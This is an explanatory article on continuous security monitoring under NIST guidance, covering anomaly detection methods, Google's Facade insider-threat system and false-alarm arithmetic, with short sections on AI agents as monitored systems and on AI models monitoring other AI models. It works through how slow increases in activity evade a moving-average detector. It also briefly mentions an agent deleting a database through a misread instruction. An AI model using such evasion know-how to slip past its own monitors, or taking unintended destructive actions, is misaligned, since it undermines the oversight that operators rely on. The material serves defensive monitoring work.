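# Continuous monitoring of AI systems as a security control, and the use of AI to do the monitoring

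## What is continuous monitoring, and what makes it a security control?

Continuous monitoring means watching an organisation's computer systems, and the safeguards that protect them, for as long as the systems run. It developed in response to an older routine, in which inspectors examined a system once, before launch, and managers then relied on the result. Banks, hospitals, cloud companies and government offices all do some version of it. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems and whose publications anyone may use. Organisations now use AI to do the monitoring, and they also run AI systems that need to be monitored.

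### Controls, and why one check goes out of date

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place to reduce a security risk. NIST's glossary entry *security control* defines the term in relation to three properties of a system and its information: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody has altered it improperly) and availability (it is there when people need it). *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (Radack, 2011) counts management and operational safeguards as well as technical ones, so a yearly risk review, a guard on the server-room door and a second code at sign-in are all controls.

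An assessor must also be able to test a control. NIST lists hundreds of controls in SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Assessors who use this catalogue check whether staff implemented a control correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the result the organisation wanted. A control can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, a company may require a second code at sign-in, and the software may work perfectly, but the control fails the third test if the help desk turns off the requirement for any caller who sounds hurried.

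Before a US federal system goes live, a senior official reviews the assessors' results, accepts the remaining risk and authorises the system to operate. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) point out in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* that these results come from one point in time, while the system and its surroundings keep changing. Staff may add servers, an administrator may loosen a setting to fix an urgent fault and forget to restore it, or researchers may publish a flaw in a program that looked sound when it was inspected. The favourable inspection report is then out of date.

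US rules closed this gap in stages. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, required agencies to review their controls and make sure that changes to a system did not weaken its security. A 2002 law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, required at least one assessment a year. By 2011 the office's instructions asked for ongoing monitoring, often enough to support decisions about risk. In September of that year NIST published the guide by Dempsey and colleagues, which security staff call SP 800-137. NIST's document history for the guide lists only the final 2011 version, so it remains the reference text.

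### The definition and the six steps

Dempsey and colleagues define continuous monitoring as staying aware, over time, of an organisation's information security, its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, "to support organizational risk management decisions". Under this definition, the purpose of monitoring is to inform decisions, so an organisation that collects data nobody acts on falls short.

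In SP 800-137, "continuous" means often enough to support risk-based security decisions. A footnote in the guide acknowledges that data collection, however frequent, happens at discrete intervals. Dempsey and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every aspect of every control all the time. They recommend reasonable frequencies, with sampling where people do the checks by hand. One control may therefore be checked daily and another yearly, and a security incident or a new threat is a reason to change the interval.

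The process has six steps. An example from the guide, an organisation's list of its devices, shows how they fit together. The hospital and its numbers are invented.

1. Define a strategy. Senior managers settle how much risk they will tolerate. The hospital decides that it cannot accept unknown devices on the network that holds patient records.
2. Establish a programme. Staff choose what to measure, how often to measure it, how often to assess each control, and which tools to use. Here the measure is the share of connected devices that appear on the list, and the interval is one night.
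3. Implement the programme. Staff collect the data, and automate the collection where they can. A scanner compares the network with the list every night.
4. Analyse and report. One morning the scan shows eleven devices that are not on the list, and analysts look for the cause. Dempsey and colleagues suggest several: staff may be ignoring the procedure for connecting equipment, the procedure may be out of date, the inventory tool may be faulty, or an attack may be under way.
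5. Respond. An organisation can reduce a risk, accept it, share or transfer it, or avoid it altogether. The hospital disconnects two devices that nobody recognises, adds nine to the list and retrains the ward that plugged them in.
6. Review and update. Managers ask whether a nightly scan is frequent enough and whether the measure still tells them anything useful, and then revise the strategy.

Dempsey and colleagues consider having a plan to act on the data at least as important as collecting it. They also warn that dashboards can give managers a false sense of security if nobody keeps checking whether the numbers are still relevant. The hospital, for example, could score 100% by adding every unknown device to the list without finding out what it is.

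### Two jobs under one name

People use "continuous monitoring" to mean either checking that safeguards still work or watching activity on a system for signs of attack. SP 800-53 has separate controls for the two activities. The hospital's nightly scan is mainly the first kind, and a guard watching camera screens would be an example of the second.

NIST's control CA-7, "Continuous Monitoring", covers the checking of safeguards. It requires an organisation to choose metrics for each system, decide how often to monitor them and assess controls, correlate and analyse the results, respond to them, and report the system's security status to named people. NIST also lists enhancements, which are additions that strengthen a control. One is to monitor whether the measures against a risk are effective, whether staff have carried out the required measures, and whether the system or its surroundings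 have changed. Another is to check that controls do not obstruct one another. NIST gives the example of encryption on an internal network, which protects the traffic but can also stop security tools from inspecting it.

Controls SI-4 and AU-6 cover monitoring. SI-4, "System Monitoring", requires an organisation to monitor a system for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorised connections, to place monitoring devices where they will collect essential information, and to analyse the events and anomalies they detect. The organisation must also obtain legal advice about the monitoring, since monitoring a system usually means monitoring its users. AU-6 requires staff to review logs, the records that systems keep of events, at a set frequency for inappropriate or unusual activity. They must report their findings to named people and review logs more closely when credible information indicates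 a higher risk.

System monitoring and continuous monitoring depend on each other. NIST describes system monitoring as an integral part of continuous monitoring and treats its output as an input to the wider programme. The monitoring tools are also safeguards, so continuous monitoring has to include checking that they work. A broken sensor raises no alerts, so it can be mistaken for a working one that has nothing to detect. One enhancement of SI-4 consists of testing the monitoring tools.

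In all three controls, NIST writes "organization-defined frequency" and leaves each organisation to fill in the figure. This lets a small office and a defence contractor use the same catalogue, but an assessor can learn little from a control's name about how closely anyone is watching and has to read the values each organisation filled in.

### From a sign-in to a decision

A sign-in to a company's mail server shows how continuous monitoring works. At 03:12, someone uses the account of an accountant in Leeds to sign in from Brazil, where she has never signed in before.

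The mail server writes a log record of the sign-in. SP 800-53 lists six facts that such a record must establish: what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. This record shows a successful sign-in to the mail server at 03:12, from a certain network address, under the accountant's name. It does not show that the address is in Brazil. Another program has to look up the address in a table of locations, and only the accountant's earlier records can show that the country is new for her. Telemetry is the records that a system sends out about its own activity: logs like this one, summaries of network traffic, and traces that follow a single request from program to program. NIST notes that such records create a privacy risk, especially where they show patterns or times of use. For example, a year of sign-in records can reveal much about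 the accountant's working hours and travels.

The server then forwards the record to a central store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many machines so that staff can search and compare them. The central copy also guards against tampering, because an intruder who has taken over the mail server can delete the records there but not the copies in a separate, well-protected store. The rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, call for a SIEM or similar system with centralised, tamper-resistant logging (*Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing*, 2026).

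Inside the SIEM, a rule compares the new record with the accountant's baseline, a description of her normal behaviour, and raises an alert. NIST lists attempts to access information from unexpected locations among the anomalies to look for. It also advises organisations to build profiles of common traffic and events and use them to tune their tools, which can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

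Security staff judge such a rule by three measures. Suppose that the company sees 1,010 sign-ins in a month, 10 of them by intruders, and that the rule flags eight of the intruders' sign-ins and 20 harmless ones. Recall is the share of attacks that the rule flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The two intruders it missed may have connected through a rented server in Britain. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the rule flags, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are attacks, 8 out of 28, or about 29%. The person reading the alerts notices precision, because five of every seven alerts are false alarms.

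That person usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives alerts, investigates them and responds. The analyst has to find out whether the accountant is on holiday or somebody has stolen her password. The log record alone cannot show which, but other records can. One enhancement of AU-6 has organisations compare log records with records of physical access to buildings. If the accountant's pass opened the office door in Leeds at six the previous evening, and she is back at her desk at eight in the morning, she did not sign in from São Paulo in between.

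In the last step, the analyst decides whether to close the alert, phone the accountant, end the session and reset the password, or pass the case to the people who handle serious incidents. When software responds automatically, NIST recommends the least disruptive action that will stop the suspicious event, which can be a request for a human response. An alert can also reveal a failed control. If company policy requires a second code at every sign-in but the intruder needed only a password, CA-7 requires someone to find out why the control failed and where else it has failed.

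Few rulebooks require this whole path. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* and *System and Information Integrity (SI)* require log review and system monitoring for cloud services in Classes B, C and D. They require system-generated alerts only in Classes C and D, and the comparison with door records only in D, the class with the most requirements. They do not require profiles of normal traffic or automatic responses in any of the three classes.

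### Four terms for AI systems

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. People use it by giving it written instructions, and it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on language models.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it runs the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. An agent asked to find out why a payment failed might open a log, query a database, correct a file and run a test, without a person approving each step.

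A tool call is an action the agent takes through a program or service that its operators have given it. The model only writes a request naming the tool and the inputs, and a conventional program carries it out. Other software can therefore record, inspect or refuse the request before it is carried out.

A transcript is the full record of an agent's task: the instructions, the material it read, its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. An ordinary log might show that an account deleted a file at 14:05, while the transcript also includes the instruction the agent was following and any reasoning it wrote beforehand. A transcript is far longer than a log record, and much of it is free text, which can't be checked with rules about countries or clock times.

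### AI as the watcher and as the watched

In the 2011 guide, Dempsey and colleagues observed that automated tools often recognise patterns in large volumes of data that human analysts miss, but they left the interpretation of findings to people. Machine learning extends the pattern-finding. Language models can also do some of the work the guide reserved for analysts, because they can read an alert, gather the related records and write up a conclusion. NIST's *News & Updates* for August 2026 announced a draft guide to using AI for cybersecurity analysis and reporting.

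AI can also be the system being monitored. In November 2026 NIST published the findings of a workshop on incidents that involve AI systems, covering both attacks on those systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report's title uses "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one. NIST is also adapting the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems.

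The sign-in example is a poor fit for unintended actions. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a customer database may do so from its usual machine, under its own account, with permissions its operators gave it, so a search for intruders would find nothing.

AI is both the monitor and the monitored system when an organisation uses one AI model to check another. The monitor model reads the other system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags what looks wrong, much as the SIEM rule flagged the sign-in from Brazil. Like any other detector, it has a recall, a false positive rate and a precision. Because it is a monitoring tool, NIST's enhancement on testing such tools also applies to it.

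## How do behavioural analytics and machine learning detect an attack?

The rule that flagged the accountant's sign-in from Brazil compared one event with her past behaviour. Many security tools use signature detection, which instead compares activity with descriptions of attacks that have already happened. A signature can be the fingerprint of a malicious file, a network address that criminals have used, or a sequence of commands from an earlier break-in. The tool needs an up-to-date library of signatures and outputs either a match or no match. An analyst can usually tell from a match which attack to look up.

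*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Google uses to look for employees who misuse their access. According to the paper, rules that target specific known behaviour have excellent precision and recall, but it is nearly impossible to keep them current for everything an attacker might touch, because attackers' methods, internal systems and access rights all change quickly. Google therefore runs anomaly detection alongside its rules. An anomaly detector flags whatever departs from a baseline, including attacks that nobody has described yet.

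Many early detectors followed a general model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Such a system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. For every new log record, it finds the matching profile, compares the two, reports any anomaly and updates the profile where necessary. The model does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness an intruder exploits or the kind of intrusion.

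That independence is valuable when an intruder exploits no technical weakness. If a thief types the accountant's real password, the mail server accepts it and writes the same kind of record that it writes every morning, so no signature matches. But the thief does not share her habits. She signs in from Leeds at about half past eight, works in two or three folders and rarely downloads anything large. The thief will probably have to search folders that she never opens to find what they want.

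Behavioural analytics applies this idea to a whole organisation. Vendors sell it as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The "entities" are devices and programs, which have their own profiles.

### Scoring a user against her own past

The simplest profile consists of an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the daily figures usually vary. To calculate them, a system needs some weeks of daily counts for one user. It outputs a score: the number of standard deviations between today's count and the average. Suppose that the accountant opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 12. On a day when her account opens 130 files, the score is

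(130 − 40) / 12 = 7.5

With a threshold of 3, the system raises an alert at anything above 76 files, so 130 is well above the limit. The score depends on the spread as well as the average. A colleague who also averages 40 files, but with a standard deviation of 30, would score exactly 3 for the same 130 files and raise no alert. A thief using the accountant's account who takes only 70 files a day scores 2.5 and also raises no alert.

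Countries and program names have no average, so a profile has to score them by rarity. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) tested scoring each term in log messages by the negative logarithm of its frequency. If 498 of the accountant's last 500 sign-ins came from Britain and two from France, a British sign-in scores close to zero and a French one about 5.5. Brazil does not appear in those 500 sign-ins, so it has no such score. For unseen terms, Nyyssölä and colleagues used a simpler detector, which counts how many terms in a new record never appeared in the training data.

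Any fixed profile goes out of date, because people change jobs and busy seasons come round. A system can use a moving average instead, which takes in each new day and lets the older ones fade. Suppose that the newest day has a weight of 0.1:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

Suppose also that the spread stays at 30% of the baseline, as 12 files is of 40, and that a patient thief takes over the account and opens 2% more files each day. The baseline climbs behind the count, and within about a month both are rising at the same pace. For the baseline to grow by 2% a day, 0.9 plus 0.1 times the ratio of count to baseline must equal 1.02, so each day's count is then 20% above the baseline. The score therefore settles at 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.7, which looks like an ordinary day. After 35 days the thief is opening 80 files a day instead of 40, and the baseline has climbed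 to about 67.

By the same arithmetic, the thief could increase the volume by 8% a day, doubling it in nine days, and the score would still settle below the threshold. The score settles at the daily rise divided by the product of the weight and the spread, which here is 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.3), or about 2.7. Real counts vary from day to day, so at 8% some days would probably cross the threshold by chance, but few would at 2%.

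A profile frozen at a mean of 40 files and a standard deviation of 12 would take 33 days to catch the thief who opens 2% more files each day. It would also flag an honest accountant who took on a second client. One compromise is to run a second, slower average beside the first. If that average gives the newest day a weight of 0.01, the thief's score passes 3 on day 42, when the thief is opening more than twice the original number of files.

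### Comparing a user with colleagues

The thief can raise the accountant's baseline by using her account, but the rest of the accounts team's behaviour stays the same. Peer-group comparison therefore measures the distance between one user and the group. It needs the same counts for everyone and a list of who belongs together, such as people who share a job title or a manager. It also works for a new employee with no history.

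Counts of activity can miss a small theft, whether a system compares them with a user's past or with a team. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that measures of volume catch only blatant thefts, and only after the fact, whereas a thief may want only a single file of chip designs. Facade therefore scores every access separately, based on whether this kind of person normally opens this kind of resource.

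The system describes a user by her type of job, how long she has been at the company and the people she works with. These are the people she meets, those who review her code or whose code she reviews, and those who share her manager or cost centre. It describes a document, database table or internal website by the people who have opened it before, with more weight for frequent visitors, and ignores its contents. Separate neural networks turn the two descriptions into two lists of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the lists. Because the system never relies on a user's name, an employee who changes teams gets a new description the next day, and the model does not need retraining.

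Google had too few real insider attacks to train on, so the developers made up their own anomalies. They took a year of ordinary accesses and paired users with things that other people had opened. If Alice opened one document and Bob another, the two made-up examples are Alice with Bob's document and Bob with Alice's. The networks learn to place the real pairs close together and the made-up pairs far apart. Some of the made-up pairs are harmless, since Alice may well have business with Bob's document. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, given enough data, such errors do not matter, and that the resulting ranking follows a quantity known as lift:

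lift = P(access, given this kind of user) / P(access by anyone)

Lift is the share of a group's accesses that go to a resource, divided by the share for the whole company, and a low lift is suspicious. If one access in 1,000 across a company goes to the payroll folder, and the figure among payroll staff is one in 50, their lift is 20. If the figure among engineers is one in 100,000, their lift is 0.01. Dividing by the company-wide share means that payroll clerks don't look suspicious just because the folder is rarely used.

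### Many measurements at once

Seventy files, a large upload or a late evening may each be normal for the accountant, but all three on the same day may not be. An isolation forest analyses many such measurements together. It needs a table with one row per user per day (or per session) and a numerical column for each measurement, and nobody has to label the attacks. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in 2008 in *Isolation Forest*. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) explains that it works because anomalies are few and different from the other records, which makes them easy to separate.

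1. Draw a random sample of rows, for instance 256.
2. Pick a column at random, pick a random value within its range, and split the rows at that value.
3. Split each part again in the same way until every row is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
4. Repeat with fresh samples to build many trees, and average the number of splits it took to isolate each row.

The usual score is 2^(−s/e), where s is the average number of splits needed to isolate a row and e is the number expected for the sample's size. For 256 rows, e is about 10.2, so a row isolated after an average of four splits scores 0.76 and one that needs twelve scores 0.44. A higher score means the row is more anomalous.

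An autoencoder can detect measurements that don't fit together. It is a neural network that compresses a row of, say, 50 numbers into a middle layer of five and then tries to rebuild the original 50. To do this, it must use regularities in its training data, which should be records of normal activity. If the accountant usually sends about 2 megabytes for each file she opens, the network can rebuild one column from the other. On a day when she opens 40 files and sends 4,000 megabytes, it might rebuild the second figure as about 80. The difference between the original and rebuilt rows is the reconstruction error, and a large error triggers an alarm.

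Nyyssölä and colleagues cite one such detector, AutoLog. Its developers compared it with an isolation forest on two public collections of logs, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, the sign-in rule of the previous section, with 80% recall and 29% precision, has an F1 score of 0.42. AutoLog scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two collections, and the isolation forest scored 0.70 and 0.61.

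In their own experiments, they ran four simpler detectors on seven log collections in 672 configurations, and measured how often each ranked a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal record. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detector that counts unseen terms averaged 0.662. K-means, which groups similar records and scores each new one by its distance from the nearest group's centre, averaged 0.649. The rarity score averaged 0.598 and the isolation forest 0.573.

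These averages are poor, and they hide large differences between collections, from 0.845 for the easiest to 0.466, worse than chance, for the logs of a supercomputer named Spirit. Two-thirds of Spirit's log lines are labelled as anomalies, so methods that assume anomalies are rare are unsuited to it. Removing known anomalies from the training data raised the overall average from 0.538 to 0.702, which helped more than the choice of detector did. In practice, that means training on data from a period when the organisation is fairly sure nobody was attacking it. If an intruder was already inside during that period, the detector learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

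### Events in the wrong order

An attack can consist of steps that are each ordinary. For example, an administrator might create an account, give it extra rights, copy a database and delete the account. Each of these actions might happen somewhere in a company every week, but their order reveals the attack. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied a technique from language processing to this problem. It treated a log as text and trained a neural network to predict the next entry, much as a language model predicts the next word.

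DeepLog trains on a sample of logs from normal operation. A parser reduces each entry to its fixed part, the log key, so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" and "Took 12 seconds to build instance" share one key. A program has a limited set of keys, so DeepLog's neural network can take a window of recent keys and output a probability for every key that might come next. With a window of three, the network learns from the sequence 22, 5, 11, 9 that 9 can follow 22, 5, 11.

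More than one log entry can normally come next. A program that tries to reach another machine, for example, may log that it is waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore ranks the possible keys by probability and flags the new entry as an anomaly unless its key is among the top few. If the entry passes, separate models check the values that the parser removed and the time since the previous entry. These models can flag a step that normally takes half a second and now takes forty. When an analyst marks an alert as false, the system can adjust its models to the new pattern. Du and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the logs, which is one more reason to send a copy to a separate store.

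There is some evidence that deep learning is most useful for detecting anomalies that depend on the order of log messages. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) compares detectors on three types of anomaly: an unusual kind of message, an unusual value inside a message, and a message that is odd only because of its context. Isolation forest and two other conventional methods missed most contextual anomalies, and only the two deep-learning methods, one of them DeepLog, caught them reliably. On the Spirit logs, those two reached F1 scores of about 0.7 for contextual anomalies, compared with 0.85 for unusual kinds of message. The comparison excludes anomalies that don't fall clearly into one type.

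The same approach works for sequences of human actions. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a model that learns normal sequences of user activity from CERT, a synthetic data set that mimics 1,000 employees over 17 months. Kantchelian and colleagues consider the simulated employees too predictable for a fair test.

### Learning from labelled attacks

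A supervised classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. It learns which features separate the two groups, then gives each new record a score or probability of attack. One simple type is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the sign-in came from a new device and whether it happened at night. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

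Supervised classifiers work well when new cases resemble past ones. Kantchelian and colleagues give fake reviews, abuse on social networks and fraudulent advertisements as examples. They rejected the method for detecting insider attacks because they expect the next attack to involve different people, targets and strategies. A classifier can recognise only patterns that were in its training set, a limit it shares with signatures.

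In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for six supervised detectors on two public log collections. HDFS comes from software that spreads files over many machines and holds 575,061 sessions, 2.9% of them anomalous. BGL comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, and they divided it into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, 10.1% of them anomalous. They first trained the detectors on a random 70% of each collection and tested them on the rest, then repeated this with harder splits. For HDFS, they put all sessions with the same counts of events on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the earlier logs and tested on the later ones.

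The measure is average precision, which is high when the anomalies are at the top of the ranking. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the test data.

| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, groups kept apart | BGL, random split | BGL, past to future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on event counts | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
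| Sequence model (LSTM) | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Boosted trees on the wording of messages | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The near-perfect scores come largely from repetition. In HDFS, 99.96% of sessions have the same event counts as another session, so a random split puts sessions with identical counts in both the training and test data. In BGL, 1,222 of the 2,746 message types first appear after the cut-off, and more than half of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of them. Boosted trees, a relative of the random forest, held up best there because their input was the words of each message, which give some information even when the message type is new.

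Du and colleagues also used HDFS when they reported almost 100% accuracy for DeepLog, after training on less than 1% of the entries. Xiao and colleagues did not test DeepLog, and their sequence model learned from labelled examples, so the fall from 0.999 to 0.627 doesn't apply directly to it. The fall does make the older figure a poor guide to what a company should expect from its own logs. Both collections also mostly record machine failures rather than break-ins.

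### One score per user or device

Most of these detectors produce weak evidence. A new device, a day of activity 2.5 standard deviations from the norm and a first visit to another team's folder can each have an innocent explanation, and an analyst who investigated every such signal would have no time for other work. Risk scoring adds up these signals for each user or device over a period and refers the one with the highest total to an analyst. It needs the outputs of other detectors and a reliable way to tell which events belong to the same person.

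A team can assign the points by hand or derive them from past cases. Suppose a new device turns up on 30% of the days when an intruder is using an account and on 3% of ordinary days, so the signal is ten times as likely during an attack. If the ratio is 5 for the file count and 4 for the strange folder, and the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 200. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying them, so a risk score can be a plain sum. The independence assumption can fail, however. On the day the accountant gets a new laptop, she will sign in from an unknown device, copy a lot of files and run programs she has never used before, and the sum will count one cause three times.

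Kantchelian and colleagues ran into a similar problem, because opening one web page can set off a long series of requests. If each request has an anomaly score of 0.6, ten of them add up to 6, and the busiest users rise to the top of the ranking. Facade groups similar actions and adds up only the highest score from each group. The ten requests then count as 0.6, while three unrelated actions with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 1.5. An average would also avoid the bias towards busy users, but an attacker could lower it by doing plenty of ordinary work. Facade also drops an event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, on the assumption that taking over several accounts is much harder than taking over one. For web requests, this filter cut the false positive rate at strict alert thresholds more than twentyfold.

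Google has used Facade since 2018, and Kantchelian and colleagues published their results in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. In the test, fifteen employees volunteered to act as malicious insiders for two weeks. They used their existing access to look for confidential material on one of four subjects, such as the company's next hardware product or its unpublished AI research. The researchers did not tell them which files to look for. Investigators matched 980 logged events to the attacks. The model had to find those events among the normal activity of more than 100,000 employees, who generate around ten billion events a year even after duplicates are removed. Its training data ended 90 days before the exercise.

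The highest-ranked attack event was within the top 0.0003% of all events. Analysts who checked the highest-ranked one in 100,000 events would have found four attack events, all by volunteers who were after the hardware product. At one in 10,000 they would have found volunteers from three of the four groups, but at Google's scale that means thousands of checks a day. Ranking people by their activity over the past seven days required far fewer checks. With ten investigations a day, analysts would have reached three or four of the fifteen attackers. Adding, averaging or taking the maximum of each person's scores required many times more investigations to do as well.

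Three or four out of fifteen is a recall of 20 to 27%. That may be useful against an attack that no rule describes, since there may be no other way to detect it. The figure assumes that an analyst recognises every attacker whose activity she reviews. The detector did about as well with a model a year out of date as with a fresh one. When the researchers added copies of the attack events to the training data as normal activity, it still found attack events at a check rate of one in 100,000 with up to four copies of each, but it did worse than chance with 256 copies.

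The exercise suited Facade in one respect, because the organisers asked the volunteers to look for information outside their normal work, which is the behaviour it measures. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect an employee who steals the files she works on every day, and Google relies on other defences for that. Facade also describes users by their meetings and colleagues, so it does not cover automated accounts or AI agents.

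## Why do anomaly detectors raise so many false alarms, and what helps?

Even a detector as selective as Google's Facade can leave analysts with thousands of checks a day. Much of that burden arises because attacks make up a tiny share of network activity, so a detector that rarely errs on any single event can still produce far more false alerts than true ones.

### Rare attacks and small error rates

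Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, and 20 of them belong to attacks. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 18 of the malicious events and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Its precision is 18 out of 1,018, or 1.8%. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, one day's alerts take about 170 hours, or a full shift for 21 people.

The general formula is

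precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all events that are malicious, here 0.00002), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would add two true alerts a day and lift the precision only to 2.0%. Lowering the false positive rate does much more, as these figures for a recall of 90% show:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
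|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

For an alert to be as likely true as false, the detector can flag no more than about one in 55,000 harmless events. The sign-in rule from the first section had a precision of 29% because intruders made 1% of the sign-ins in that example. With the same recall and false positive rate, the rule would produce 16 true alerts and 20,000 false ones on this company's events.

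Judging a detector by its error rates without considering how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives the base rate used above. Even with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, only 66% of the alarms would be real at perfect recall, and 58% at 70% recall. In published test results, every anomaly detector he plotted had a false positive rate at least ten times what he required, while the best signature detectors came close to his requirement.

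Axelsson also doubted that security staff would cope with so many false alarms. He knew of no experiments on them, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. He did not expect the odds of an alarm being real to improve, since faster computers write more log records and he doubted that attacks would multiply as quickly.

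His calculation assumes, as he discusses himself, that an attack touches only a handful of records. A thief who uses a stolen account for a week leaves many more, so one reply to the base-rate problem is to judge accounts instead of events. If the million events come from 1,000 accounts and thieves control two of them, the base rate is 0.2%, a hundred times higher. A detector that kept its 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate would flag, on average, 1.8 stolen accounts and one honest one, a precision of 64%.

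Those rates are hard to maintain. An account that produces 1,000 events a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one false flag each day. An account's score therefore has to weigh its events together, as Facade does when it ranks people, rather than depend on whether any single event was flagged.

A company can also require two signals to agree before it raises an alert. If it adds a second detector with the same recall and false positive rate, and the two make errors independently, both would flag 16 of the malicious events and about one harmless event a day, for a precision of 94%. But real detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same unusual events. If one in ten of the first detector's false alerts also triggers the second, 100 false alerts remain and precision drops to 14%. The second signal therefore adds little unless it relies on a different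 kind of evidence.

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a detector built on this idea. It scores activity on a computer from three views (the attributes of programs and files, the structure of their connections, and the causal links between them) and combines the scores by voting. On benchmark data from DARPA, the US defence research agency, it was more accurate and produced fewer false positives than single-view detectors, and it also beat simpler ways of combining the views. The reviewers who accepted the paper wanted the errors broken down by attack, to show whether the gains hold across attacks.

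Checking events in stages relies on the same arithmetic and saves the slower check for a few of them. Given 20 malicious events and about a million harmless ones, a fast first filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate passes on 19 malicious events and about 10,000 harmless ones, which raises the base rate about 95-fold. If the slower check has the same error rates on what it receives, it leaves about 18 true alerts and 100 false ones. This second check might be a program that gathers more records, a language model or a person. An attack that the first filter misses never reaches the second check, so the first filter needs high recall even if that means many false flags.

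### Attacks unlike the training data

By 2010 machine learning worked well in spam filters and online shops, yet security teams rarely used it to find intruders. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this was mainly because machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its training data than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data cover all ordinary activity, and network traffic varies too much for that.

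They added that mistakes do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. An anomaly detector also reports only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four detectors on a public benchmark of network traffic. The attacks fell into six families, including floods of traffic, port scans and password guessing. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless traffic. When the training data included all six families, the detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro then retrained them six times, leaving out a different family each time, and measured how much of the missing family they caught. On average, the random forest caught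 76%, boosted trees 40%, and the two neural networks 26% and 23%.

Disguising a known attack made much less difference. When Zaro altered packet sizes, timing and other features that an attacker controls, the detectors still caught at least 91%. This matches the pattern Sommer and Paxson described, since the altered attacks stayed closer to the training examples than the new families did. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap in detection between known and new attacks.

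Even so, the random forest caught three-quarters of attacks from families it had never seen, so a trained detector can be useful against new attacks, though its success depends heavily on the attack. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a harsher test on the same benchmark, with two stealthy families left out of the training data. At their normal thresholds, the detectors caught none of the 159 malicious connections. Their overall F1 score still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless, so the score did not reflect the missed attacks.

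### Why published results look better

Such flattering scores are common. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from the previous decade of the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper and a third settled disputes. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The journal version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), reports that unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In 73%, training used information that a working detector would not have, such as data from the future. Nearly half tested their system only in the laboratory. The papers acknowledged only 22% of the problems.

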